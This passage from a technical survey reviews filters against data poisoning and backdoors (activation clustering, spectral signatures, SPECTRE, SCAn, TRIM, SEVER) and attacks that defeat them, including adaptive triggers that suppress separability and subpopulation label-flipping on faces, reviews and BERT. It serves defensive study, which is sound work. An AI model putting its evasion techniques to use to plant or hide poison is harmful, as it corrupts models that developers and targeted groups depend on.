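The third test, *exclusionary reclassification*, takes more computation. The defender trains a new network on everything except one cluster, then uses it to classify the omitted examples. Let $l$ be the number of examples that receive their recorded label, and $p$ the number that receive the most common other label. The defender treats the cluster as poison if $l/p$ is below 1. A network trained without the stickered stop signs should classify them mostly as stop signs, which gives a ratio near zero. It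 should still classify most real speed-limit signs correctly.

### Results on digits, street signs and film reviews

Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in three data sets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added a small pattern to the corner of some images and labeled each as the next digit up. In LISA, a set of American street signs, they used the stickered stop signs. In film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, they added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labeled them negative.

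When poison made up 10% of each digit class, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean. It made no mistakes on the street signs at 15% or 33% poison, or on the reviews at 10%. Clustering the digits' raw pixels instead of their activations reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from nearly 100% to 15.8%.

All these poison shares are high for a single class. Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor in the street-sign data with a poison share of 10% or less. The experiments therefore don't show how well k-means detects a backdoor that needs only a few poisoned examples.

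The researchers also ran the three tests on ten classes, each with and without poison. The results had these ranges:

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller cluster's share of the class | 9–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.07–0.11 |
| Ratio $l/p$ for the suspect cluster | 0–0.13 | 3.5–315.5 |

Only exclusionary reclassification left a wide gap between poisoned and clean classes. Their silhouette scores overlapped, and the class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. Their cluster sizes nearly overlapped, since the poisoned warning signs split 29 to 71 and two clean digit classes split 30 to 70.

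Even exclusionary reclassification could, in principle, flag clean data as poisoned. The new network recognized only 57% of the excluded cluster of clean 5s, but the ratio was still 9.4 because the errors were spread over several other digits. But if a rare kind of van looks like a truck, a network trained without those vans may classify most of them as trucks. Their ratio would then fall below 1, as it does for poison.

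A defender who finds a poisoned cluster can relabel its images instead of deleting them. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits the label of the class they came from and continued training. Error rates on a mix of clean and triggered images fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%. This took 14 passes through the relabeled images, compared with 80 passes through the full data for retraining from scratch. Relabeling keeps images that deletion would lose, but it makes a mistake more harmful. If the cluster is actually a clean minority, its images get false labels, as in a label-flipping attack.

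### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues use the same score as SEVER, but with representations in place of gradients, and they compute it separately for each class. If $R(x_i)$ is an example's representation, $\bar R$ the class average and $v$ the top right singular vector of the centered representations, the score is

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

For spectral signatures, the defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poison points. The filter removes 1.5 times that many examples from every class, starting with the highest outlier scores, and the defender retrains the network once from random weights. Unlike activation clustering, the method doesn't check whether a class contains poison before removing examples, so clean classes lose as many examples as poisoned ones.

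A theorem gives conditions under which the score works. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of a class is poison, with $\pi<1/2$, and that the average representations of poison and clean examples are a distance $\Delta$ apart. Suppose also that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. (Tran and colleagues write $\varepsilon$ for $\pi$.) If

$$\Delta^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\pi}$$

then some threshold on the score exists that fewer than a share $\pi$ of the clean examples exceed, and that fewer than a share $\pi$ of the poison examples fall below.

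As with SEVER's gradients, mixing the two groups adds $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between their averages. If this is large compared with $\sigma^2$, the class varies most along that line, and $v$ must point roughly along it. For example, if $\pi=0.05$ and $\Delta=12\sigma$, the gap adds $0.0475\times144\sigma^2$, or about $6.8\sigma^2$, to the variance along the line, while no direction at right angles to it has a variance above $\sigma^2$. The class average lies $0.6\sigma$ from the clean average and $11.4\sigma$ from the poison average. If $v$ points exactly along the line, a poison example at its group's average scores about $130\sigma^2$ and a clean one $0.36\sigma^2$.

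The required distance grows as the poison becomes rarer, from about $7.7\sigma$ when 10% of the class is poison to about $11\sigma$ at 5% and $24\sigma$ at 1%.

The theorem holds whether or not the smaller group is poison. If 5% of a class consists of clean examples whose average representation is $12\sigma$ from that of the rest, the calculation is the same, and those clean examples receive the high scores.

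### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with eight pairs of source and target classes and several triggers. They added 250 or 500 poison images, equal to 5% or 10% of the clean images in the target class. The triggers were a single colored pixel or a small shape. Four of the runs were:

| Target class and number of poison images | Backdoor success, before → after filtering | Same rate in a clean network | Accuracy on clean images, before → after | Poison left |
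|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, 250 | 89.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.2% → 93.0% | 7 |
| Cat, 500 | 99.1% → 8.2% | 8.0% | 92.3% → 92.6% | 0 |
| Bird, 250 | 74.2% → 2.0% | 1.2% | 92.3% → 92.6% | 57 |
| Deer, 250 | 97.0% → 2.6% | 1.1% | 93.3% → 92.8% | 1 |

A clean network also mistakes some triggered images for the target class, so it serves as the baseline. In the second row, it labels 8% of them "cat". After filtering, this error rate was at most one percentage point above the clean network's in 35 of the 36 runs with the main network. In the remaining run, shown in the fourth row, it was 1.5 points above. In the third row, the filter missed 57 poison images, too few to keep the backdoor working.

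Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%, the same as for a network trained on clean data, even though the filter must have deleted many clean images. With a bound of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of those are poisoned, so its precision cannot exceed 7%. The other 3,500 or more are clean images, about 7% of the data set. The remaining images were evidently enough to maintain average accuracy.

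This filter needed representations too, because it found no usable signal in raw pixels. The length of the representation vectors alone did not separate poison from clean images well enough, but the poison clearly raised the largest singular value of a class's representations. When Tran and colleagues added planes labeled as birds, that value rose from 1,194 to 1,613 for the class "bird". When they added cars labeled as cats, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884 for "cat".

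### Tests on mixed classes

Both groups of researchers tested whether natural variety within a class would confuse their methods. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Activation clustering still separated poison from clean images with 99.9% accuracy. It also made no errors on the class of warning signs, which range from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of pets and poisoned it with cars. Their filter removed all the poison and cut the backdoor success rate from 89.8–99.7% to at most 0.3%. Accuracy on clean images was about 94%.

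Chen and colleagues suggest that the network did not learn to represent 7s and 8s very differently because it never had to distinguish them within the merged class. But poisoned examples resemble their source class, which the network must distinguish from the target class.

The explanation is plausible for groups like these, but a clean group that resembles another class may stand out from the rest of its own class, as poison does. For example, a network trained to tell vans from trucks may represent truck-like vans differently from other vans. The mixed classes also consisted of a few large groups. Cats and dogs each made up half of the pets, so neither could be the small outlying group that the score picks out. The researchers measured how much poison the filters caught but didn't check which clean images they deleted.

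### The assumption that poison and clean examples separate

Both methods assume that poison and clean examples of the same class form distinct groups in the representation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, call this *latent separability*. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that detecting backdoored examples is an ill-defined task unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack.

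For these filters, separation has to be large relative to the other variation in the class. The quantity $\pi(1-\pi)\Delta^2$ from the theorem also applies to k-means. Dividing a class into two groups lowers the average squared distance to the nearest center by exactly this amount, where $\pi$ is the smaller group's share and $\Delta$ is the distance between the groups' averages. k-means looks for the division that lowers it most.

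Suppose that a class has two natural halves, such as photographs taken by day and by night, with averages a distance $\delta$ apart. Separating them reduces the mean squared distance to the cluster centers by $0.25\,\delta^2$. If 3% of the class is poison, and its average is a distance $\Delta$ from the clean average, separating the poison reduces it by only $0.029\,\Delta^2$. k-means will therefore split day from night unless $\Delta$ is at least about 2.9 times $\delta$. With 15% poison, a factor of 1.4 is enough.

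This may explain why activation clustering looked so good in the original experiments. Qi and colleagues later ran it on CIFAR-10 with 150 poison images, about 3% of the target class. It removed none of the poison from a *blend* attack, in which the trigger is a faint picture laid over the whole image. With 300 poison images, it removed 85%. For another attack, whose trigger varies from image to image, the same increase in poison images raised the share removed from 31% to 96%.

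### Poison that does not separate

Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade their method without controlling the training process, but they called for more work on the question. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) used a different kind of poison, correctly labeled images that look like ordinary members of the target class and don't contain the trigger. Slight changes to the pixels give each image a representation close to that of a source image with the trigger. A network trained on these images then misclassifies source images that carry the trigger.

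The attack was tested on ten pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each pair, a classifier was trained to tell the two classes apart, with 100 poison images added to 800 clean ones in the target class. The classifiers correctly labeled 98.2% of clean test images but only 43.7% of source images with the trigger.

The researchers then applied spectral signatures, specifying which class was poisoned, which a real defender would not know. The method removed 135 of the 900 images in that class. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the 135 were poisoned. In the other two, 8 and 55 were poisoned.

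Deleting 135 images at random would have removed 15 poison images on average, so the filter did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. In eight pairs it removed none, because the poison images lay closer to the class average along $v$ than many clean ones did. Deleting only clean images raised the number of poison images per 100 clean ones in the class from 12.5 to 15. Saha and colleagues don't report accuracy or attack success after filtering, so the effect on the classifier is unknown.

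The setup favored the attacker because Saha and colleagues froze all but the last layer of a network already trained on ImageNet, so training on the poison couldn't change the representation. Tran and colleagues had expected separation because a network learns to amplify any signal that helps it predict the label, which a frozen network can't do. The experiment is still relevant in practice because many developers adapt existing networks this way. When Saha and colleagues trained the last three layers, the attack became weaker but still worked.

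### Clean data that does separate

Latent separability also requires that clean classes not fall into distinct groups. Spectral signatures does not check this, and two of the tests in activation clustering check it poorly. Later studies of activation clustering usually delete any cluster that makes up less than 35% of its class. Under that rule, the two clean digit classes that split 30 to 70 in Chen and colleagues' experiments would each have lost 30% of their images.

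Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide evidence from larger networks in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They looked for triggers that fool unpoisoned networks and found 315 of these natural backdoors in 56 networks downloaded from the internet. The backdoors exploit features that the networks learned from ordinary data.

Silhouette scores for ImageNet networks overlapped heavily between image sets that were entirely clean and sets that also contained images with a natural trigger. Many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers, so activation clustering would have flagged those clean sets first.

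Tao and colleagues added the triggers to validation images and poisoned no training data. The overlap shows that silhouette scores cannot pick out inputs with natural triggers, which is a different task from filtering a training set. Inputs with an injected trigger might well separate more clearly. The high scores of the clean sets still apply to filtering, because they don't depend on the triggers. They show that an ordinary class can score as if it contained two clusters.

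### Two attempted repairs: SCAn and SPECTRE

Two defenses from 2021 still rely on poisoned and clean examples being separable but aim to measure the separation better. The first, SCAn, by Tang and colleagues, splits each image's representation into an identity part, which reflects the class, and a variation part, which reflects everything else, according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023). It estimates the two parts by expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing hidden quantities and refitting a model to the guesses. It then examines the distribution of the variation part to decide whether a class is contaminated.

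*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness of spectral signatures, which rely on the direction of greatest variation even though it may have nothing to do with the poison.

Suppose the clean examples of a class have a variance of 100 along direction A, perhaps because of lighting, and of 1 along direction B. Poison makes up 3% of the class and lies 8 units from the clean average along B. This is eight standard deviations, so the two groups hardly overlap. But the poison raises the variance along B only to about 2.9, so the top singular vector still points along A, and spectral signatures deletes the images with the most unusual lighting.

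SPECTRE first rescales the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which is called *whitening*. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the clean examples' average and covariance, each representation $h$ becomes

$$\tilde h=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu)$$

In the example, the variance along A becomes 1 and the variance along B stays at 2.9, so B now stands out. SPECTRE then scores the examples with a measure that generalizes the squared projection to several directions at once.

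The defender has to estimate the clean covariance from the poisoned data alone. If $\hat\Sigma$ were the ordinary covariance of all the examples, whitening would shrink the variance along B to 1 as well and erase the signal. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, which limit the influence of a small share of outliers. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that whitening and robust estimation are both necessary under its assumptions. It constructs cases in which filtering cannot reduce the poison's share of the data if it skips whitening or whitens with a non-robust covariance.

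Whitening should also amplify some rare clean groups. A clean group that makes up 3% of a class and lies eight standard deviations away along a low-variance direction has the same statistics as the poison in the example. A robust estimator would treat its members as outliers, and SPECTRE would give them high scores.

Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely whenever one of their benchmark attacks had succeeded. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on distilled data, small synthetic training sets that stand in for much larger ones. There, SPECTRE detected the poison well in some cases but could not separate it from clean data in others, including some based on CIFAR-10.

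### Attacks designed to suppress separation

Qi and colleagues tested all four defenses against six existing attacks and two of their own. Their attacks include some images that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. The network must therefore combine the trigger with the image's ordinary features, which makes the representations of poisoned and clean examples more similar. The attacks also use weaker and more varied triggers in training than at test time, which keeps the backdoor effective.

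The main experiments used CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabeled poison images per attack and results averaged over three runs. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of triggered images that receive the attacker's label, followed by the percentage accuracy on clean images. "Patch" is a small fixed pattern. In the "one-source" attack, from Tang and colleagues, the trigger works only on images from one class.

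| Defense | No poison | Patch | Blend | One-source | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 92.0 | 99.9 / 91.5 | 89.0 / 91.7 | 96.5 / 91.8 | 76.5 / 91.6 | 97.5 / 91.5 |
| Spectral signatures | – / 90.9 | 1.3 / 91.4 | 58.6 / 91.5 | 96.4 / 91.6 | 62.0 / 91.5 | 93.1 / 91.5 |
| Activation clustering | – / 92.0 | 1.1 / 91.4 | 87.8 / 91.7 | 65.2 / 91.6 | 76.0 / 91.6 | 97.5 / 91.5 |
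| SCAn | – / 92.0 | 1.0 / 91.1 | 87.8 / 91.7 | 0.5 / 90.8 | 78.2 / 91.6 | 97.5 / 91.5 |
| SPECTRE | – / 91.6 | 0.8 / 91.7 | 5.7 / 91.7 | 1.7 / 91.6 | 69.0 / 91.4 | 94.8 / 91.6 |

The deletions behind these results were as follows, with recall first and the false-positive rate second:

| Defense | Patch | Blend | One-source | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0 / 4.2 | 53.8 / 4.4 | 62.9 / 4.3 | 13.3 / 4.5 | 10.0 / 4.5 |
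| Activation clustering | 100.0 / 7.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SCAn | 99.1 / 3.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| SPECTRE | 100.0 / 0.2 | 96.4 / 0.2 | 100.0 / 0.2 | 6.9 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.5 |

Every defense stopped the simple patch. SPECTRE also stopped the other five existing attacks, including the three not shown, a real improvement on the older methods. All four defenses failed against the adaptive attacks, even though Qi and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the images) and reported each defense's better result.

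Accuracy on clean images barely changes across the first table, even where a filter left the backdoor intact, so a defender who checked only that accuracy could not tell whether the filter had worked.

Recall, the share of poisoned examples a filter removes, can also be misleading. The spectral signatures defense removed 63% of the poison in the one-source attack, but the backdoor worked as well as before. It removed almost the same share in an attack that hides a different trigger in each image, and that attack's success rate fell from 95.3% to 1.1%. A filter can miss more poison and still stop an attack when the attack needs more examples to work.

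Activation clustering's 33% recall on the one-source attack is probably an average of runs with very different results. The method keeps or deletes a whole cluster, so it tends to catch nearly all the poison or none of it. If it caught the poison in one run out of three, average recall would be about 33% and average backdoor success would be near 65%, which matches the table.

SPECTRE has a low false-positive rate largely because it deletes images from only one class, the one that looks most suspicious. Qi and colleagues set both SPECTRE and spectral signatures to delete 225 images from each class they filter, which is 1.5 times the number of poison images. Spectral signatures filters all ten classes, so it deletes 2,250 images, of which at least 2,100 are clean. On unpoisoned data, it deleted 15% of the images, which lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.9%.

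Correctly labeled trigger images helped the adaptive blend attack evade the filters, but they also weakened the backdoor. Without any of these images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison. With 150, it removed 7%, but the backdoor's success rate without a defense fell from 89.0% to 76.5%. With 450, the success rate fell to 56.5%. The attacks also became easier to detect once the number of mislabeled images approached 1,000. Using few poison images was not enough to hide an ordinary attack, though. SPECTRE caught 84% of the poison in a standard blend attack that used only 50.

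Even in the adaptive attacks, poison and clean examples still had somewhat different distributions when Qi and colleagues used the true identity of each example to look for the best dividing line. The defenses have to find that line without knowing which examples are poison, and other variation in the class was large enough to hide the difference.

### Results beyond CIFAR-10

SPECTRE's advantage did not hold on every data set. On GTSRB, a set of German street signs, Qi and colleagues found that it removed none of the poison in three existing attacks, including the ordinary blend attack, possibly because it deletes images from only one class and leaves all the poison if it picks the wrong one. Spectral signatures caught 71–98% of the poison in the same three attacks, but also deleted 17.8% of the clean images.

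In the patch attack on the same signs, where poison made up 0.5% of the training set, spectral signatures caught all of it and deleted 25.2% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues do not report the accuracy after filtering for this data set, so the damage from those deletions is unknown. It was probably uneven, because the classes in GTSRB differ greatly in size and the filter removes the same number of images from each. At this poison rate, the filter is supposed to remove a number of images equal to 0.75% of the whole training set from every class. A sign that makes up 10% of the images would lose 7.5% of its examples, while one that makes up 1% would lose 75%.

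## What happened when the five defenses met attacks on small groups

The tests described so far used attacks that shift a whole model or plant a trigger. Jagielski and colleagues' paper on subpopulations also tested the five filters against attacks on small groups of natural inputs. TRIM and SEVER reduced the damage on average but made no difference for some groups. On one data set, activation clustering found every poison point, but it deleted a quarter of the training data and left most of the damage in place.

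### Data and models

The study covers four data sets. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, which the models classified by gender. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews, each positive or negative. UCI Adult contains 48,843 demographic records, from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The fourth is CIFAR-10.

Jagielski and colleagues adapted VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, for the face data, and BERT, a language model, for the reviews. For the small versions, they retrained only the end of each network: the last layer of VGG-16, with about 8,000 parameters, and the last of BERT's 12 blocks plus a classifier. For the large versions, they retrained all 134 million parameters in VGG-16 and all 110 million in BERT. On CIFAR-10, the small model is a simple network trained from scratch and the large one is VGG-16. UCI Adult has only one model,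 a network with a single hidden layer of ten units.

The defender, the attacker and the final test each used a separate part of every data set. For UTKFace, the defender trained on 7,000 photographs, the attacker had another 7,000, and the test set held 6,054. The attacker never saw the defender's data and knew nothing about the training procedure, but had examples from the same distribution.

### How the attacker chose a group

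One method, FeatureMatch, defines groups by recorded attributes. For faces, each group combined a race with one of four age ranges. For the income data, each group combined education, race and gender, and the researchers dropped groups with fewer than 10 or more than 100 members.

The other method, ClusterMatch, needs no attributes. The attacker trains a network on their own data, computes a representation of each example, compresses it to a few numbers and divides the examples into 100 clusters with k-means. Each cluster is a possible target. Many clusters have a theme, though they don't always correspond to a group that a person would name. One cluster of faces was mostly older white men and another was mostly older white women.

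The attack worked better when the clusters were based on a network's representations of the images instead of the raw images. On CIFAR-10 with the small model, the average target damage in the five worst-hit groups was 32.7 percentage points with representations from the last layer and 18.7 points with raw images. Changing the number of clusters to 50, 200 or 400 made little difference.

ClusterMatch groups are therefore hard cases for filters that use representations. The attacker chooses inputs that a network already represents similarly, and draws the poison from the same region.

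### Label flipping

Suppose the attacker picks a cluster with 40 members in the training set, most of them women. At a group poisoning rate of $\rho=1$, the attacker takes 40 photographs that fall in the same cluster from their own collection, labels them all "male" and adds them to the training set. The photographs are genuine and unaltered. The researchers used rates of 0.5, 1 and 2, which here would mean 20, 40 and 80 poison points.

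Using one wrong label for the whole group makes the false signal consistent. Because the poisoned examples resemble the group and little else, the model can learn that label for the group without changing many of its other predictions.

Even at the highest rate, the attack adds only 80 poisoned photographs to 7,000, a share of 1.1%. This is far below the 5% or more of a class that was poisoned in the original tests of activation clustering and spectral signatures.

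### Damage without a defense

The next table gives the average target damage, in percentage points, in the five worst-hit groups for ClusterMatch and label flipping. The last column is the average collateral damage from the same kind of attack at $\rho=1$.

| Data and model | Clean accuracy | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, small | 84.6% | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
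| Faces, large | 96.3% | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Reviews, small | 88.9% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| Reviews, large | 91.3% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 80.3% | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.3% | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| Income | 83.7% | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

In every case, the attack hurt the chosen groups far more than anyone else. The large models were more accurate on clean data but also more vulnerable. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that large models learn more specific rules for each group.

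These are the worst of about a hundred groups, so the figures overstate the damage an attack would do to a randomly chosen group. To save time, the researchers attacked only 30 clusters of reviews, ten each at low, medium and high model confidence.

FeatureMatch usually did less damage, but its targets are easier to recognize. On the income data at $\rho=2$, accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the face data, the worst-hit group was people over 60 in the "Other" category, which includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Accuracy for that group fell from 100% to 60%.

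Label flipping was the weakest attack the researchers tried on the small face model. A stronger attack also adjusted the pixels of the poison images, using an estimate of how each image would influence the trained model. In a sample of ten groups at $\rho=1$, this raised the average target damage from 8.4 to 38.6 points. The filters were probably not tested against the stronger attack, since the damage in the defense tests is in the usual range for plain label flipping.

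### How the filters were set up

Jagielski and colleagues tested the defenses mainly on the small face model and on reviews. They gave TRIM and SEVER the exact number of poison points, which a real defender would not know, to show the defenses at their best. They also limited both to five rounds because retraining the models took time.

The study treats TRIM and ITLM as one method because both keep the examples with the lowest loss and retrain, so the TRIM results below represent both. This is reasonable given their shared selection rule. But Shen and Sanghavi's good results with deep networks also depended on cutting the first rounds of training short, so the TRIM results are weaker evidence about that version of ITLM.

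Training only the last layer of the small face model suits TRIM and SEVER because it amounts to fitting a linear classifier to fixed features, which is close to the settings where these defenses have their strongest proven guarantees. The small model is also much less able than a large network to memorize the wrong labels.

### TRIM and SEVER on faces

The study reports target damage for the worst-hit ClusterMatch groups at each poisoning rate. Each cell below lists the damage in percentage points with no defense, with TRIM and with SEVER, in that order. The averages in the last column are calculated from the reported values.

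| ρ | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 / 1 / −2 | 12 / 12 / 13 | 12 / 3 / 8 | 12 / −7 / −1 | 13.0 / 2.3 / 4.5 |
| 1 | 26 / 16 / 21 | 18 / 18 / 10 | 18 / 15 / 2 | 14 / 6 / 4 | 19.0 / 13.8 / 9.3 |
| 2 | 48 / −2 / 17 | 31 / 6 / 17 | 29 / 19 / 18 | 24 / 26 / 18 | 33.0 / 12.3 / 17.5 |

A negative number means that the group did better than under the clean model. The groups in each row are ordered by undefended damage, so the ranking appears to restart at each rate. "Group 1" in the first row may therefore be a different group from "Group 1" in the last, so a column can't be read as following one group.

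Across all 12 cells, target damage averaged 22 points without a defense, 9 with TRIM and 10 with SEVER. TRIM lowered the damage in nine cells, left it unchanged in two and raised it in one. SEVER lowered it in eleven and raised it in one.

Jagielski and colleagues write that for many of the attacks, the damage under TRIM stayed about the same or even rose, and they call SEVER "similarly inconsistent". The averages look more favorable, but a defender who has to protect a particular group cannot rely on them. At $\rho=2$, TRIM reduced the damage to one group from 48 points to −2, a complete repair, but increased the damage to another from 24 to 26. The defender could not have predicted which result to expect from the damage measured without a defense.

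Neither filter was clearly better. TRIM did better than SEVER in six of the 12 cells and worse in the other six. At the highest rate, TRIM's results varied by 28 points, while SEVER repaired only part of the damage in every group, leaving 17 or 18 points.

TRIM's budget may explain its wide range. Because it deletes exactly as many examples as there are poison points, it deletes one clean example for each poison point it misses. Suppose the attacked group has 40 clean members and 80 poison points, and every deletion falls within the group. If TRIM catches 70 poison points, it also deletes 10 clean ones, leaving 10 poison points and 30 clean ones, so the correct label has a large majority. If TRIM catches 50, it deletes 30 clean ones, leaving 30 poison points and 10 clean ones. The ratio of poison to clean has then risen from 2 to 3, even though TRIM has removed 62.5% of the poison.

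In this worst case, the balance of labels improves only if TRIM's recall exceeds $\rho/(1+\rho)$, the share of the group's examples that are poison. The threshold is one third at $\rho=0.5$, one half at $\rho=1$ and two thirds at $\rho=2$. Deletions outside the group don't worsen its balance, so the real threshold would be lower. The study doesn't report recall for TRIM or SEVER, so there is no way to tell how often they exceeded the threshold. The researchers did produce a complete failure of this kind on a small synthetic data set.

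### TRIM on film reviews

TRIM did much worse on text. Jagielski and colleagues ran it on the most damaged groups of reviews at $\rho=2$. It didn't reduce target damage with the small model, and reduced it by only about 8% with the large one. The paper doesn't specify whether this means 8 percentage points or 8% of the damage, but the worst-hit group had 50.6 points of damage without a defense, so most of it would have remained either way.

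The small model had little damage to repair. Damage averaged 6.1 points across its five worst-hit groups, though it reached 20.3 points in the worst-hit one. Low damage cannot explain the result for the large model, where the average across the five worst-hit groups was 30.3 points.

Jagielski and colleagues give no results for SEVER on reviews, so the favorable averages for both filters come from one data set and its small model. The same attacks did about three times as much damage on the large face model at $\rho=1$, and the researchers didn't test whether TRIM or SEVER could reduce that damage.

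### Activation clustering and spectral signatures on faces

For the two backdoor filters, the study reports how much of the poison they found and how much data they removed. The face results are for a single attack at $\rho=1$. Without a defense, this attack caused 22.2 points of damage, which matches the damage to the worst-hit group in the main experiments. That group had about 40 members in the training set, so the attack used about 40 poison points. The last four rows of the table are calculations based on that number.

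| | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Poison found | 100% | 45% |
| Training data removed | 25.7% | 15% |
| Target damage before → after | 22.2 → 18.8 points | 22.2 → 29.0 points |
| Poison found ÷ data removed | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Poison points removed | about 40 | about 18 |
| Clean images removed | about 1,770 | about 1,040 |
| Precision | about 2% | about 2% |

Dividing the share of poison a filter finds by the share of data it removes shows how it compares with random deletion, which would score 1 on average. Both filters did well by this measure. Activation clustering removed a quarter of the images and caught all 40 poison points, while deleting as many images at random would have caught about 10. Spectral signatures caught 18, while deleting as many images at random would have caught 6.

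The highest ratio a filter can achieve depends on how much data it removes. Activation clustering removed 25.7% of the data and achieved the highest ratio possible for that amount, 3.9, but it removed too much data.

About 98% of the images that each filter removed were clean because the poison was so rare. A filter's precision, meaning the share of removed images that are poisoned, equals the poison share of the data multiplied by how many times as often the filter finds poison as random deletion does. The poison share was only about 0.6%, so a filter would have had to find poison about 88 times as often as random deletion to reach 50% precision. In the original backdoor tests, poison made up a much larger share of the affected class, so a modest ability to recognize it produced higher precision.

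The spectral signatures filter was also allowed to remove many images, about 26 for every poison point in the data. The original rule removes from each class 1.5 times the defender's upper bound on the number of poison points. TRIM and SEVER were given the exact number of poison points, so the comparison between the two pairs of filters is uneven.

As in the hidden-trigger experiment by Saha and colleagues, training changes only the last layer of the small face model, so the poison cannot alter the representations. A photograph of a woman mislabeled as a man has the same representation it would have with the correct label. It can stand out only because the filters examine each class separately and its representation is closer to those of other women than to those of most men in its recorded class. But some correctly labeled photographs of men probably lie in the same region, so a filter that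 deletes the region will delete them too.

### What activation clustering cost

Activation clustering removed all the poison, so the retrained model learned only from clean images. Apart from chance differences between training runs, the remaining 18.8 points of target damage must therefore come from the filter's deletion of clean images. This was almost as much damage to the group as the attack had caused.

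The filter also reduced accuracy outside the targeted group. This collateral damage was 3.8 points after filtering, compared with an average of 0.3 points for attacks on this model without filtering. If this attack was typical, the filter added about 3.5 points.

The following figures convert these percentages into estimated numbers of mistakes. A group with 40 members among 7,000 training images should have about 35 among the 6,054 test images, leaving about 6,020 others.

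| Extra errors compared with the clean model | Attacked group | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | about 8 | about 18 |
| Attack, then activation clustering | about 7 | about 229 |

The defense thus prevented about one mistake in the attacked group and caused about 210 in the rest of the test set. Leaving the poison in would have been much better for overall accuracy and almost no worse for the group.

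The group still suffered about five times as much damage per person as everyone else. Jagielski and colleagues chose it because it was easy to damage, and a group near the model's decision boundary may be sensitive to lost data as well as to poison. The study doesn't report which clean images the filter deleted, so it is unclear how many belonged to the group.

With spectral signatures, the rise from 22.2 to 29.0 points amounts to two or three more errors in a group of 35. The researchers describe this as little effect, which is fair for such a small difference. But the filter deleted roughly 1,000 clean images, left about 22 poison points in the data, and did not protect the group.

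### The same two filters on film reviews

On the IMDB reviews, the share of the poison found divided by the share of the data removed was about 1.4 for activation clustering and 0.9 for spectral signatures. Random deletion would average 1, so activation clustering did a little better than chance and spectral signatures slightly worse. Given the group sizes, poison made up at most about 3% of the reviews, so no more than about 5% of the reviews removed by either filter were poison.

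According to the paper's text, these tests used the small version of BERT, but its results table lists the large version. The difference matters because the large version could change almost all of its representations in response to the poison, while the small version could change only those near the end. The result is poor either way, but it is uncertain which version produced it.

The filter favored poison in the hidden-trigger experiment, but a ratio of 0.9 is too close to 1 to show that it did so here. It probably failed to find any useful signal. The poison reviews were genuine reviews with the wrong label, and their representations apparently didn't differ from those of clean reviews along the direction in which the class varied most.

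### How much of this is noise

The groups are so small that many of the differences in these tests could be due to chance. With 35 test images, one image changes the error rate by 2.9 points. An error rate of around 35% on that many images has a standard error of about 8 points from the choice of test images alone. With TRIM, damage to the fourth group at $\rho=2$ rose from 24 to 26 points, a difference of about one image. TRIM clearly didn't help that group, but it is doubtful that it made things worse.

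Training adds further variation. The study gives the damage to the worst-hit group of faces twice, once in the main attack results and once in the defense results. The model, the attack and the poisoning rates appear to be the same, but the numbers differ:

| Damage to the worst-hit group | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack experiments | 22.2 | 22.2 | 55.6 |
| Defense experiments | 16 | 26 | 48 |

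The gaps are between 4 and 8 points, about as large as many of the filters' apparent effects. An early version of the study, which Jagielski and colleagues presented in 2019, shows similar jumps on the income data. The highest damage in any cluster fell from 92.3 to 66.7 points when the attacker added a fifth more poison, even though the researchers averaged over three trials. The 2021 version attributes such reversals to the unpredictable effects of training neural networks.

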